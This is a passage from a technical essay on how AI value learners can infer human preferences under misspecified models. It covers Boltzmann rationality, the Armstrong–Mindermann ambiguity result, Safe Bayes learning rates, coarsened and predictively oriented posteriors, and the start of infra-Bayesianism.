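| Agent's human model | To learn the best course of action | To rank every course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | No error is harmless | Impossible even with the correct model |
| Boltzmann-rational | Harmless if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β is harmless |

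This result supports Boltzmann rationality as a default, since people often make mistakes that the formula does not describe but still choose the best option most often. It does not cover the procrastinator, who waited on eight days out of nine when working was best. A wrong β also scales the rewards up or down, even though it leaves their ranking intact, and this could matter when an agent weighs them against a fixed penalty for asking a question.

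Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Their test is strict, because the agent must find exactly which policies are best. They expect small errors to have small effects, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines how large the effects are. Hong and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence grows in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but the multiplier is large for people who care about the distant future. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors near 0.99, the bound is about 40,000 times the error.

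### When every reward fits

Hong and colleagues assumed that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this fails if the human model can be anything. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Suppose an agent knows exactly what she would do in every situation. It still can't tell what she wants, because for any reward function there is a planner that would produce the same behaviour. A customer who always buys vanilla could be any of these people:

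| What she wants | How she chooses | What the agent should buy her |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla is worth 1, chocolate 0 | Always takes the best | Vanilla |
| Vanilla is worth −1, chocolate 0 | Always takes the worst | Chocolate |
| Both are worth 0 | Buys vanilla from fixed habit | Either |

The second and third explanations look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

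1. Any explanation can be turned into the behaviour by a short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A short instruction also turns the behaviour into an explanation of each kind in the table. For instance, the agent can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. All three kinds are therefore close to the simplest possible.
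3. A realistic explanation has to separate what she wants from her mistakes, which takes more information than her behaviour contains. It is therefore more complex than the explanations in the table.
4. Reversing the sign of any reward function and adapting the planner to match takes another short instruction. The true explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

Under the reward in step 2, every mistake counts as intended, so if she keeps forgetting her password, the conclusion is that she enjoys resetting it. Step 3 is the least certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, that people's answers can change with the order of the questions, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from biases, despite a very long search.

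But step 4 is a problem even without step 3. If the reversing instruction is 10 bits long, and the prior halves with each extra bit, simplicity can favour either the truth or its opposite by at most about 1,000 to 1.

Program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is very short, but only by already knowing the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann found that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

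### Exchanging false certainty for ambiguity

This limits what richer human models can achieve. Suppose the ice-cream agent allows a 1% chance that a customer is contrary and tends to buy the flavour she likes less. After she buys vanilla five times, the agent has nearly ruled out that she is an ordinary customer who prefers chocolate. But a contrary customer who prefers chocolate would buy vanilla just as often as an ordinary customer who prefers vanilla. The odds between those two therefore stay at 99 to 1, just as the agent's doubt about the polite diner stayed at 10%. This agent can never be more than 99% sure that she prefers vanilla, whereas the original agent was 99.995% sure.

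If the designer had started with a 30% chance that she was contrary, the agent would never become more than 70% confident that she wasn't. Asking her may not help, because answering a question is also behaviour, and a contrary person might name the wrong flavour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with scientific theories that make identical predictions. The ambiguity does no harm there, because a scientist can use either theory, but an agent that serves someone has to choose between chocolate and vanilla.

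An agent with a small model of human behaviour can thus become certain of something false, while an agent with a very large one can be unable to learn what people want. Being unable to learn is safer only if the agent responds sensibly to its uncertainty and the designer chose a reasonable prior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if any reward function is possible, then whatever an agent does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

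Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough for the agent to learn the rest from data. Skalse and Abate's result suggests that these assumptions could be quite weak. If the designer can assume that people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often, the agent can learn the best course of action, provided that it also understands the environment and how much people care about the future. This assumption rules out both the contrary customer and the procrastinator, so a designer would need to know in which situations it holds.

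Lang and Forré give an example of how one assumption can replace missing data. A system has to write stories for a child, who may care about rule-breaking, unusual storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. From her ratings of four suitably chosen stories, it can calculate exactly how much she values each feature. If the only scary story is left out, it can't determine whether she likes being scared. But if the designer knows that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the three remaining ratings are enough. If that isn't true of this child, the system will misjudge her preferences with the same certainty.

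Other kinds of evidence can help. In the security flaw example, showing the person another piece of code with a flaw she does notice removes the ambiguity, provided the system knows what she noticed. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a decision was made. They imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and believe she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe he has the better hand. If the player were a computer program, someone could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from the opponent's manner. To do the same with a person, the system would have to know what the activity in her brain means.

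## Safe Bayes: learning how much to trust each observation

A designer who can't say what is wrong with an agent's model can still make the agent learn from it more slowly. The generalised posterior does this by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

P(r | data) = P(data | r)^η · P(r) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent never moves from its prior. At η = 0.5, two observations count as much as one normally would. Statisticians also call this tempering the likelihood.

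For the ice-cream agent, setting η to 0.5 changes the odds exactly as halving β would, but it leads to a different prediction of the customer's behaviour. With β halved to 1, the agent expects her to pick her favourite 73% of the time, while with η at 0.5 and β still 2, it expects 88%.

The right learning rate can correct the width of a posterior. The agent that assumed a scatter of 1 in the diner's ratings, when it was really 1.3, had 95% intervals that contained her true opinion only 87% of the time. In a bell-curve model, raising the likelihood to the power η has the same effect on the agent's beliefs about her opinion as dividing the assumed noise variance by η. A learning rate of 1/1.3², or 0.59, therefore brings the coverage back to 95%. If the real scatter were 0.5, the right rate would be 4, and the agent should learn faster than it would under Bayes' rule.

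A designer who knew the real scatter would put it in the model, so the practical problem is to find η from the data. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, warn against setting η too high or too low. If it is too high, the agent is overconfident, and if it is too low, the agent learns too little from what it has seen.

### How Safe Bayes chooses the rate

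Safe Bayes tries a list of learning rates and keeps the one that would have worked best so far. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values between 1 and 1/256 in their main experiments. For each value, the algorithm goes through the data in order:

1. Start with the prior and a total loss of zero.
2. Before updating on the next observation, work out the log-loss of every hypothesis on it.
3. Average these losses, weighting each hypothesis by its current posterior probability, and add the result to the total.
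4. Update on the observation using this value of η, then return to step 2 until the data run out.

The algorithm then picks the η with the lowest total, or the largest such η if several tie. In symbols, the total for each η is

Σᵢ Σᵣ P_η(r | first i − 1 observations) · [−log P(xᵢ | r)].

For the five vanilla purchases from the shop that had no chocolate, the vanilla hypothesis has a loss of 0.13 per purchase and the chocolate hypothesis has a loss of 2.13. The agent's total loss is 1.9 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 0.5 and 2.8 at η = 0.4. Safe Bayes therefore picks η = 1, which leaves the agent with odds of 22,000 to 1 in favor of the vanilla hypothesis. The purchases fit that hypothesis very well, so the faster the agent settles on it, the lower the agent's loss.

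Safe Bayes helps the posterior reach the pseudo-true model in cases where ordinary Bayes struggles to, but it doesn't help when that model is itself wrong about what the person wants, as it is here and with the polite diner. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to use the method on human preferences. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge the limitation, writing that if the best-fitting hypothesis is bad at the task, the designer needs a new model or a different loss function.

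### Why the averaged prediction is the wrong score

A Bayesian's first instinct would be to put a prior on η and learn it like any other unknown. Doing so would score each η by the log-loss of the agent's averaged prediction,

−log Σᵣ P_η(r | data so far) · P(x | r).

Picking the η with the best averaged predictions differs from Safe Bayes only in the order of the logarithm and the average. But when Grünwald and van Ommen tried it, η came out close to 1 and didn't help. The learning rate is there because the model's assumptions fail, so they see no reason to expect those assumptions to give the right value. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) likewise recommends choosing η by an outside criterion, such as the loss on test data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) returns to the Bayesian approach.

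The customer who picks vanilla half the time shows why the order matters. Her agent considers only rates of 40% and 60%. When it considers them equally likely, its averaged prediction is 50%, which is exactly right and has a log-loss of 0.693. Each hypothesis alone has an average log-loss of 0.714, so the averaged prediction is better than either hypothesis in the model. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because better predictions also allow a shorter encoding of the data.

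The score for ordinary Bayes reflects this good prediction, even though neither hypothesis is good on its own. That does no harm if the agent only needs to predict behaviour, as measured by log-loss, and Grünwald and van Ommen say ordinary Bayes is the right tool for that. But a value learner acts on reward functions, and each one belongs to a particular hypothesis, so the posterior must favour hypotheses that are good individually. Safe Bayes averages the losses of the individual hypotheses, so combining bad hypotheses whose errors cancel doesn't improve its score.

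The difference between the two scores also works as a warning. It is close to zero when the posterior has concentrated, with nearly all the probability on hypotheses that make the same prediction. Under some conditions, an agent that believes its model should expect the total difference to grow very slowly. In an exact tie, the total grows roughly as the square root of the number of choices, because it increases each time the two flavours have been chosen equally often and the posterior returns to even odds. The agent may look certain on any given day even though its posterior has failed to concentrate over a long period.

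### Half the points at zero

In Grünwald and van Ommen's best-known example, a coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The agent predicts y from x using polynomials with up to 50 terms, and it assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. These polynomials include the correct curve, a flat line at zero, and only the assumption about noise is wrong. A person who rates familiar dishes consistently and new ones erratically might produce similar data.

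Ordinary Bayes put most of its probability on more and more complex polynomials as the data came in, and its predictions swung well away from zero, even though the noiseless points lie exactly on the right line. With 100 points, Safe Bayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Ordinary Bayes also predicted well when it was given only the points with noise.

Hypercompression causes this problem. A wiggly polynomial can pass close to many of the noisy points, so it can be paired with a low noise level, which predicts the exact zeros extremely well. The wiggly polynomials mostly agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their average prediction is confident at zero and uncertain everywhere else. This is much like the real data, even though no single hypothesis in the model has noise that varies with x. The average therefore predicts better than the flat line, and ordinary Bayes gives weight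 to the wiggly polynomials despite their wrong shapes.

In the main version of the experiment, the agent had 50 inputs, of which only four mattered. Until about 100 observations, ordinary Bayes had roughly three times the squared error of the best hypothesis and underestimated its own error. After about 90 observations, its averaged predictions were more than 30 nats ahead of the best hypothesis. If the model and prior had been right, a lead of K nats over the true hypothesis would have had a probability of at most e^−K, which is about 1 in 10 trillion for 30 nats.

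Ordinary Bayes did eventually recover, but it needed much more data with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with an unlimited number of inputs it might never recover. This matters for value learning because adding hypotheses is a natural response to misspecification, and here adding them made the problem worse. The extra inputs hardly affected Safe Bayes, though it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in this experiment when the model was correct.

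They admit that they chose a nasty example, and they leave open how often such data occur in practice. Adding a little noise to the noiseless points reduced the effect. With one alternative prior, ordinary Bayes worked on the original example but failed when the share of noiseless points increased. Several standard methods for choosing between models also had severe problems with these data.

Grünwald proved in 2012 that Safe Bayes concentrates on the pseudo-true model if the data are independent draws, the prior gives enough probability to models near it, and no single observation can favour one hypothesis over another by more than some fixed factor. Boltzmann-rational choice with bounded rewards meets the last condition, and for the ice-cream agent the factor is 7.4. However, the proof applies to an average of the posteriors from every stage of learning, which is awkward for an agent to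 act on.

### Choices between two options

Much of the data on human preferences consists of choices between two options, A and B. For these, Boltzmann rationality gives

P(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))).

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2020) extended generalised Bayes to models of this kind.

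Their theory relies on a requirement called the central condition. Let f* be the best hypothesis in the model. The condition is that for every other hypothesis f, the average of

(P(x | f) / P(x | f*))^η

over the real data is at most 1. If it holds at some learning rate, then at any lower rate the posterior will concentrate near f*, given a suitable prior. For a correct model it holds at every η up to 1.

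In the earlier near-tie, where the customer picks vanilla half the time and the agent considers rates of 42% and 60%, the condition holds for η up to about 0.11. At that value of η, the chance that the agent ever becomes more than 99% sure of the worse hypothesis is at most 1 in 99, because its tempered odds on that hypothesis never rise on average. With ordinary Bayes, the agent was more than 99% sure of the worse hypothesis after 1,000 choices in 14.8% of datasets. But tempering slows learning, so the agent needs about 5,600 choices on average to reach 99% confidence in the better hypothesis, compared with about 620 under ordinary Bayes.

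But the agent can't calculate 0.11 without already knowing how often she picks vanilla, and Safe Bayes would not reliably find it. Over 1,000 choices, the expected totals for η = 1 and η = 0.11 differ by less than 1 nat, while chance typically shifts the difference by several nats. The problem is worse when both hypotheses predict equally badly, because no positive learning rate then satisfies the central condition. The expected total is also the same for every η, so the rate Safe Bayes picks depends on chance.

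De Heide and colleagues proved that some positive η satisfies the condition for a broad class of models. They assume that the inputs and parameters are bounded, that extreme outcomes are rare, and that the model gets the average outcome right for every input. The model can still be badly wrong about the noise. But with two options, the average outcome is the probability of picking A, so a model that gets it right for every input is correctly specified. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a misspecified model of pairwise choices, although they suspect that the condition often holds without the assumption about averages.

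In their logistic experiment, a fixed learning rate of 0.125 predicted clearly better than ordinary Bayes on simulated data with 25 irrelevant inputs. This doesn't settle the matter, because the best prediction was 50% whatever the inputs, and the prior was already centred there, so an agent that learned less was bound to do better. When the best coefficients were far from zero, they found a learning rate above 1 worked best.

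They also tested Safe Bayes on real data, using a linear model to predict temperatures in Seattle and air pollution in London. Safe Bayes chose a rate below 1 in both cases and modestly reduced the squared error compared with ordinary Bayes, by 2% and 5%.

Safe Bayes is also very slow, because it computes a new posterior after every observation for every learning rate it tries. With 25 rates and 10,000 comparisons, that is 250,000 posteriors. De Heide and colleagues' program for logistic regression could not handle models with many inputs even at a single fixed rate.

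### Other ways to choose the learning rate

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested Safe Bayes against three alternatives. Holmes and Walker set η so that the agent expects to gain as much information from the real data as it would if its model were right. Lyddon and colleagues choose η so that the spread of the posterior matches that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin target coverage directly by resampling the observed data with replacement and adjusting η until 95% of the resulting credible regions contain the original estimate.

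Wu and Martin tried each method on linear regression, with noise that varied with one of the inputs, and on logistic regression, with a curve of the wrong shape. With severe misspecification and 400 observations, the nominal 95% regions performed as follows:

| Method | Average η, linear | Coverage, linear | Coverage, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 95% | 24% |
| Safe Bayes | 0.78 | 84% | 29% |
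| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 24% |

In the linear case, the posterior had the right centre and only its width was wrong, which a learning rate can fix. Syring and Martin's method corrected the width, although nobody has proved that it always will. In the logistic case, the centre was wrong. Coverage was about 74% with 100 observations and fell as more data arrived, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

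In the logistic case, the aim was to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. Wu and Martin got a much better answer by dropping the logistic model and scoring each possible threshold by how many patients it misclassified. Syring and Martin's method then achieved 96% coverage, and Safe Bayes 62%. Wu and Martin could do this because the patients had reported whether they felt better, so the data measured what the study needed to know. The polite diner's ratings don't measure her opinion, and changing the loss function wouldn't remove the extra point.

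Another proposal is to choose η by comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, as in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024).

All these methods use a fixed dataset, but an agent that serves someone has to adjust as it goes. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) presents a method for this situation. The agent uses a Gaussian process to search for the highest point of an unknown function, as an assistant might look for someone's favourite ice cream by serving different ones. This kind of agent keeps sampling near the best point it has found, and can become so confident about that area that it stops looking elsewhere.

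After each result, Li and Luo's agent compares the squared errors of its past predictions with the errors it expected, and sets the learning rate to

√[(average predicted variance + noise variance) / (average predicted variance + average squared error)],

or to 1 if this is larger. A surprising rating now affects the agent's confidence, as it doesn't in a Gaussian process with fixed settings. For the earlier agent that expected a rating of 1.7 and received −2, the rule would lower the learning rate to about 0.27 and leave the variance halfway between the two ice creams at 0.16 instead of 0.05. The agent would at least notice that something was off, though it would still be more confident than it should be.

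They compared tempering with ordinary updating on 61 test problems, using four kinds of noise and three rules for choosing where to sample. Tempering won on more problems than it lost in nine of the twelve combinations of noise and sampling rule, and drew in one. With bell-curve noise and the most common sampling rule, it won on 39 problems and lost on 17. Results were mixed when the noise had occasional extreme values. Their theory covers only a fixed learning rate and suggests that very low rates can backfire because the agent ignores good evidence.

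Nobody appears to have published work that uses Safe Bayes to learn rewards from human behaviour. Hong and colleagues suggested future research on making reward inference more robust to misspecification, but did not propose a method. The closest method is Qiao and colleagues' ensemble of reward models, whose weights include a likelihood raised to a power. The evidence that tempering helps therefore comes from other problems, mostly regression.

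### A fixed learning rate only delays the collapse

A fixed learning rate, even a well-chosen one, can't keep an agent uncertain for long. Suppose the customer who picks evenly has made a million choices, and vanilla is ahead by 1,000, a typical surplus. The log odds for the 60% hypothesis over the 40% hypothesis are 405 under ordinary Bayes and 162 with η = 0.4, so the agent is practically certain in both cases.

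| Choices observed | Chance of a posterior between 0.01 and 0.99, η = 1 | Same chance, η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.272 | 0.641 |
| 10,000 | 0.0876 | 0.228 |
| 100,000 | 0.0277 | 0.073 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0088 | 0.023 |

With η = 0.4, the agent needs a surplus 2.5 times as large to reach the same confidence. Surpluses grow as the square root of the number of choices, so this takes about six times as many choices. After 1,000 choices, the agent's confidence exceeds 0.998, the level at which the off-switch robot stopped asking, in 22% of datasets instead of nearly two thirds. After 10,000 choices, the share rises to 70%.

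The delay could still be useful. An assistant that learns from a few hundred choices may never reach the stage where tempering stops helping, and people may correct its mistakes in the meantime. The delay is shorter when the evidence is consistently misleading, as in the shop with no chocolate, where the agent needs only 2.5 times as many purchases to become just as sure of its mistake.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved a related result, that with a moderate or large sample the choice of learning rate η makes almost no difference to the agent's predictions. At any fixed positive η, the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting parameter value as data accumulate, so the agent's predictions approach those of that single value. This also holds for misspecified models. The best hypothesis in a wrong model usually makes predictions with the wrong amount of uncertainty, and tempering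 can't correct that.

The proof assumes that the posterior concentrates, which it failed to do in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, so the two findings are compatible. McLatchie and colleagues also agree that tempering can improve predictions in small samples.

Their result is less damaging for a value learner than it sounds, because an agent's decision whether to ask a question depends on its uncertainty over rewards as well as its predictions. Suppose the diner has given 100 ratings, and the agent assumes a scatter of 1. Lowering η from 1 to 0.4 raises the standard deviation of its prediction for her next rating only from 1.005 to 1.012. But its 95% interval for her real opinion widens from 0.20 either side to 0.31, which gives it more reason to ask. As ratings accumulate, however, even the wider interval shrinks towards zero.

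To stay unsure in an exact tie, the agent would need a learning rate that falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Some learning theorists use a rate of 1/√n for data that an adversary might have chosen, but *Learning the learning rate*, the abstract for a Fields Institute talk on Safe Bayes, describes it as too low for ordinary data.

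## Beliefs built to stay uncertain however much data arrives

A fixed learning rate only delays certainty, because it discounts each observation by the same factor while observations keep accumulating. To stay uncertain permanently, an agent needs some other limit on its beliefs. One method caps the total amount the agent can learn. Another keeps weight on several hypotheses as long as their combined predictions are better than those of the best single hypothesis. A third has the agent use sets of probabilities instead of single ones and judge each action by the worst case in the set.

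### Capping the evidence

*Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) treats the data an agent sees as a slightly corrupted version of data that would have fitted its model. Bayes' rule assumes the two datasets are identical. Miller and Dunson assume only that they are close, and call the resulting distribution a coarsened posterior.

The agent doesn't know how large the corruption is. It assumes that the KL divergence between the observed and uncorrupted frequencies is below some tolerance, and gives that tolerance an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the tolerance exceeds d with probability exp(−αd). The learning rate follows from these assumptions in three steps.

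1. With unlimited data, the uncorrupted frequencies would match a true hypothesis f exactly. The agent should therefore multiply the prior probability of f by exp(−α · D), where D is the KL divergence of f from the observed frequencies.
2. The average log-likelihood of the n observations under f equals −D plus a term that is the same for every hypothesis. Multiplying by exp(−α · D) therefore has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power α/n.
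3. With limited data, the uncorrupted frequencies also scatter around f by chance, with a variance proportional to 1/n. The tolerance adds a variance proportional to 1/α. Together they make n observations worth only 1/(1/n + 1/α).

Dividing this number by n gives the learning rate:

η = α / (α + n).

The data never counts for more than α observations, however much arrives. With α = 100, the agent treats 10 choices as about 9, 100 choices as 50, and a million choices as just under 100. The third step is an approximation. Miller and Dunson derived it for data with finitely many possible values and extended it to other data by a looser argument.

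They tested it on whether the success rate of a repeated experiment is exactly one half. The alternative was any other rate between 0 and 1, and both hypotheses started at even odds. Near one half, a shift of ε in the rate produces a KL divergence of about 2ε². They wanted to tolerate errors of about 2 percentage points, so they set α to 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250.

They then generated data with a success rate of 51%, as if a small fault had shifted a true rate of one half. Ordinary Bayes favoured one half at first, but the probability it gave one half fell towards zero as the data accumulated. After 100,000 results with 51% successes, the odds against one half are about 1.9 million to 1. The coarsened posterior kept a high probability on one half, with a limit of about 96% by their formula. With data at 56%, well outside the tolerance, it correctly rejected one half, and the limit of that probability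 is 0.3%.

The cap also keeps the agent uncertain when the customer picks evenly but the agent considers only vanilla rates of 40% and 60%. If α is 100, which allows for shifts of about 7 percentage points, a typical surplus of 1,000 choices for one flavor after a million choices gives log odds of 0.04 instead of 405. The agent is then 51% sure of one rate and 49% sure of the other. If she really picks vanilla 60% of the time, the surplus is about 200,000 and the log odds are about 8, or 3,300 to 1. The agent can still learn a real preference, but only as well as ordinary Bayes could from 100 choices.

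An even split is most likely to mislead this agent when it has seen about α choices. After 100 choices, the agent is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis in 2% of datasets, compared with 27% for ordinary Bayes. From then on, its confidence tends to fall because the learning rate shrinks faster than the surplus grows.

### Who sets the cap

With unlimited data, the log odds of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 approach α(D₂ − D₁), where D₁ and D₂ are their KL divergences from the truth. So the cap prevents certainty only when the two hypotheses fit about equally well. In the shop with no chocolate, the divergences differed by 2. At α = 100, five vanilla purchases count as 4.8, and the agent reaches odds of 14,000 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 without the cap. In the long run, its log odds approach 200.

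A designer who worried about chocolate being out of stock could choose a smaller α. In a shop with no chocolate, a chocolate lover buys vanilla every time, a divergence of 2.13 from her usual behaviour. Allowing for a corruption of that size means setting α to about 0.5. The agent would then never be more than 73% sure that the customer in that shop prefers vanilla. However, even after watching a vanilla lover for years in a shop that sells both flavours, it would never be more than 68% sure that she prefers vanilla.

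Miller and Dunson set α from the amount of corruption they expect, which is easier to do for a laboratory instrument with a known error rate than for a person's habits. They say the method's main disadvantage is that the posterior can be wider than necessary when the model is better than expected. A designer who expected the diner to add a point to her ratings out of politeness would set α to 2, and the agent's 95% interval for her opinion would always extend at least 1.4 points either side of her average rating, even if she turned out to be honest.

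The cap also makes the agent slow to respond to new evidence. Every observation gets the same learning rate, which falls as the total number of observations grows. After 10,000 purchases at α = 100, one request for chocolate divides the odds on vanilla by 1.02, whereas ordinary Bayes would divide them by 7.4. If her tastes change, the agent will need roughly as many new purchases as it has old ones before it notices. The agent can therefore be unsure and still hardly react to anything she does next, unless the designer counts her requests separately from her purchases.

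Coarsening is more clearly useful when a flexible model starts to infer structure that isn't there. Miller and Dunson generated data from two groups, each with a lopsided distribution, and fitted a mixture of bell curves with an unknown number of groups. As the data grew, the ordinary posterior added more and more bell curves to reproduce the lopsided shapes, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. An agent that sorts people into types by their behaviour could similarly mistake a flaw in its model for a new type of person, and coarsening would make that less likely.

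### Scoring the mixture instead of its members

The coarsened posterior still scores each hypothesis separately. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose scoring the combined prediction. The difference is easiest to see if we write Bayes' rule as an optimisation. Let Q be any way of spreading weight over the hypotheses. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises

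−(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵣ Q(r) · log P(xᵢ | r) + D(Q, prior)/n.

The first part is the average of the hypotheses' log-losses, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The predictively oriented posterior minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ log [Σᵣ Q(r) · P(xᵢ | r)] + D(Q, prior)/λ,

where λ sets how much the prior matters and grows roughly as √n in their theory. The first part is now the log-loss of the average prediction.

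The penalty fades in both cases as data accumulate. Ordinary Bayes minimizes the average of the hypotheses' losses, which is lowest when all the weight is on the hypothesis with the smallest loss, so it collapses onto that hypothesis. The alternative minimizes the loss of the hypotheses' averaged prediction, and the weight stays spread out when averaging gives a lower loss than any single hypothesis.

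For the customer who picks evenly, the 40% and 60% hypotheses are equally wrong, so their average loss is the same however the weight is split. But if the weight on the 60% hypothesis is w, the combined prediction for vanilla is 0.4 + 0.2w, which is exactly right at w = ½. The predictively oriented posterior therefore tends to half weight on each hypothesis. If she picked vanilla 510 times in 1,000, the best weight on the 60% hypothesis would be 55%, before the prior pulls it back a little towards half, whereas ordinary Bayes gave odds of 3,300 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis.

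The two constructions differ when she has a mild preference. This is the weight that each gives the 60% hypothesis after a very large number of choices:

| How often she picks vanilla | Ordinary Bayes | Coarsened, α = 100 | Predictively oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Near 0% or 100%, by chance | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 100% | 84% | 60% |
| 55% | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| 60% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |

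The predictively oriented posterior, shown in the last column, needs no α. If one of the hypotheses is true, the weight settles on it, and if the truth lies between them, the weight stays divided in the proportion that predicts best. Stacking does something similar for a list of models, but the predictively oriented posterior includes a prior and works for continuous parameters.

McLatchie and colleagues proved that when one of the hypotheses is true, the new posterior soon predicts about as well as the ordinary one. When some mixture of hypotheses predicts better than every single hypothesis, the new posterior predicts better than the ordinary one, given enough data. If some mixture matches the truth exactly, as one does for the even split, the new posterior's predictions converge to the truth.

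One simulation used 1,000 points scattered over a square. Points in the top left quarter were always labelled 0, points in the bottom right were always labelled 1, and a coin toss decided the rest. No single logistic regression can reproduce this pattern, but an equal mixture of two can if one separates left from right and the other separates top from bottom. Ordinary Bayes settled on one diagonal boundary and was overconfident in the quarters with random labels. The predictively oriented posterior found both boundaries in the mixture. A couple who share an account but care about different features could produce a similar pattern of choices.

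They also fitted a logistic model to 5,988 putts by professional golfers. The ordinary posterior settled on a single value for how quickly success falls with distance. The predictively oriented posterior had two peaks, and they suggest the peaks might reflect two groups of golfers. A designer could take a split like this as a sign that one simple model doesn't describe everyone in the data.

### What the weights mean

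The weights roughly measure the share of the data that each hypothesis explains best, which need not be the probability that a reward function is right. In the example of the mother who buys ice cream for herself and her daughter, the predictively oriented posterior gives half its weight to a buyer who loves vanilla and half to a buyer who loves chocolate. An agent that read these weights as probabilities would think that the buyer had one favourite and that a single question would reveal it, when it actually needs to know each day who the ice cream is for.

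The weights can also spread out when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose the diner's ratings scatter around her real opinion with a standard deviation of 1.3, but the agent assumes 1. After a million ratings, their average will almost certainly be within 0.004 of her opinion. But a single opinion with a scatter of 1 predicts too narrow a range of ratings. To match the real range, the weights have to spread over many possible opinions, with a standard deviation of 0.83. They will stay that spread out however many more ratings arrive, even though the agent could work out her opinion almost exactly from the average.

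The weights can also collapse when the agent should stay uncertain. If a shop has no chocolate, a customer buys vanilla every time, and the mixture that best predicts her purchases puts all its weight on the hypothesis that she prefers vanilla. If a diner politely overstates her opinion of the food by one point, the weight settles on an opinion one point too high. When the model is wrong, the weights stay spread out only if a mixture of hypotheses predicts better than the best single hypothesis.

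Unlike Safe Bayes, the predictively oriented posterior gives hypotheses credit for errors that cancel out. It is the better choice for an agent that must predict what people will do, such as one stocking a freezer for a household. For an agent inferring what one person really wants, the posterior's uncertainty is at best a hint.

It is also awkward to use in an agent that learns as it goes. McLatchie and colleagues note that there is no simple rule for updating the current posterior with a new observation. The agent has to keep its data and solve the optimisation again. Their original method solved it using interacting particles, each representing one setting of the parameters, and needed careful tuning.

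McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, made the calculation much easier. They fix the number of particles, m, and treat the whole group as one large parameter. The group's probability density then has an explicit formula, so standard sampling programs can draw from it. For a given dataset, the error in the resulting posterior shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. Their theory suggests increasing m roughly as the square root of the number of observations, which means about a hundred particles for tens of thousands of observations.

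One test of the predictively oriented posterior used crime records from 85 regions of France in the 1830s. With 256 particles, a standard sampler took about four hours to produce 4,000 draws, while one designed for this posterior took about two minutes. With 16 particles, the posterior took about as long to compute as the ordinary Bayesian one and predicted crime counts in left-out regions significantly better. In another test, on neutrons scattering off calcium, the ordinary posterior's 68% prediction range contained only half the measurements, and the predictively oriented posterior described their spread much better.

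Another test simulated an epidemic in which the infection rate dropped partway through, as it might after a lockdown, and fitted a model that assumed a constant rate. Ordinary Bayes concentrated on a single compromise rate, while the predictively oriented posterior gave wider predictions. A value learner would face a similar problem if a person's tastes changed while the data was being collected, but none of these tests involved human preferences.

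### Sets of probabilities and their worst case

Both constructions so far end with a single probability for each event. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, lets an agent leave some probabilities undecided. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a mathematical framework for non-realizability, the learning theorists' term for misspecification. A robot can't hold an exact model of a world that contains people and is far more complicated than itself, but it might still hold a true partial description.

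Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can describe how objects move with ordinary probabilities, but can describe the people in the house only with a set of possible probabilities. They define an imprecise belief as a closed convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. The expected reward under such a set Ψ is the lowest that any member gives:

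E_Ψ[reward] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[reward].

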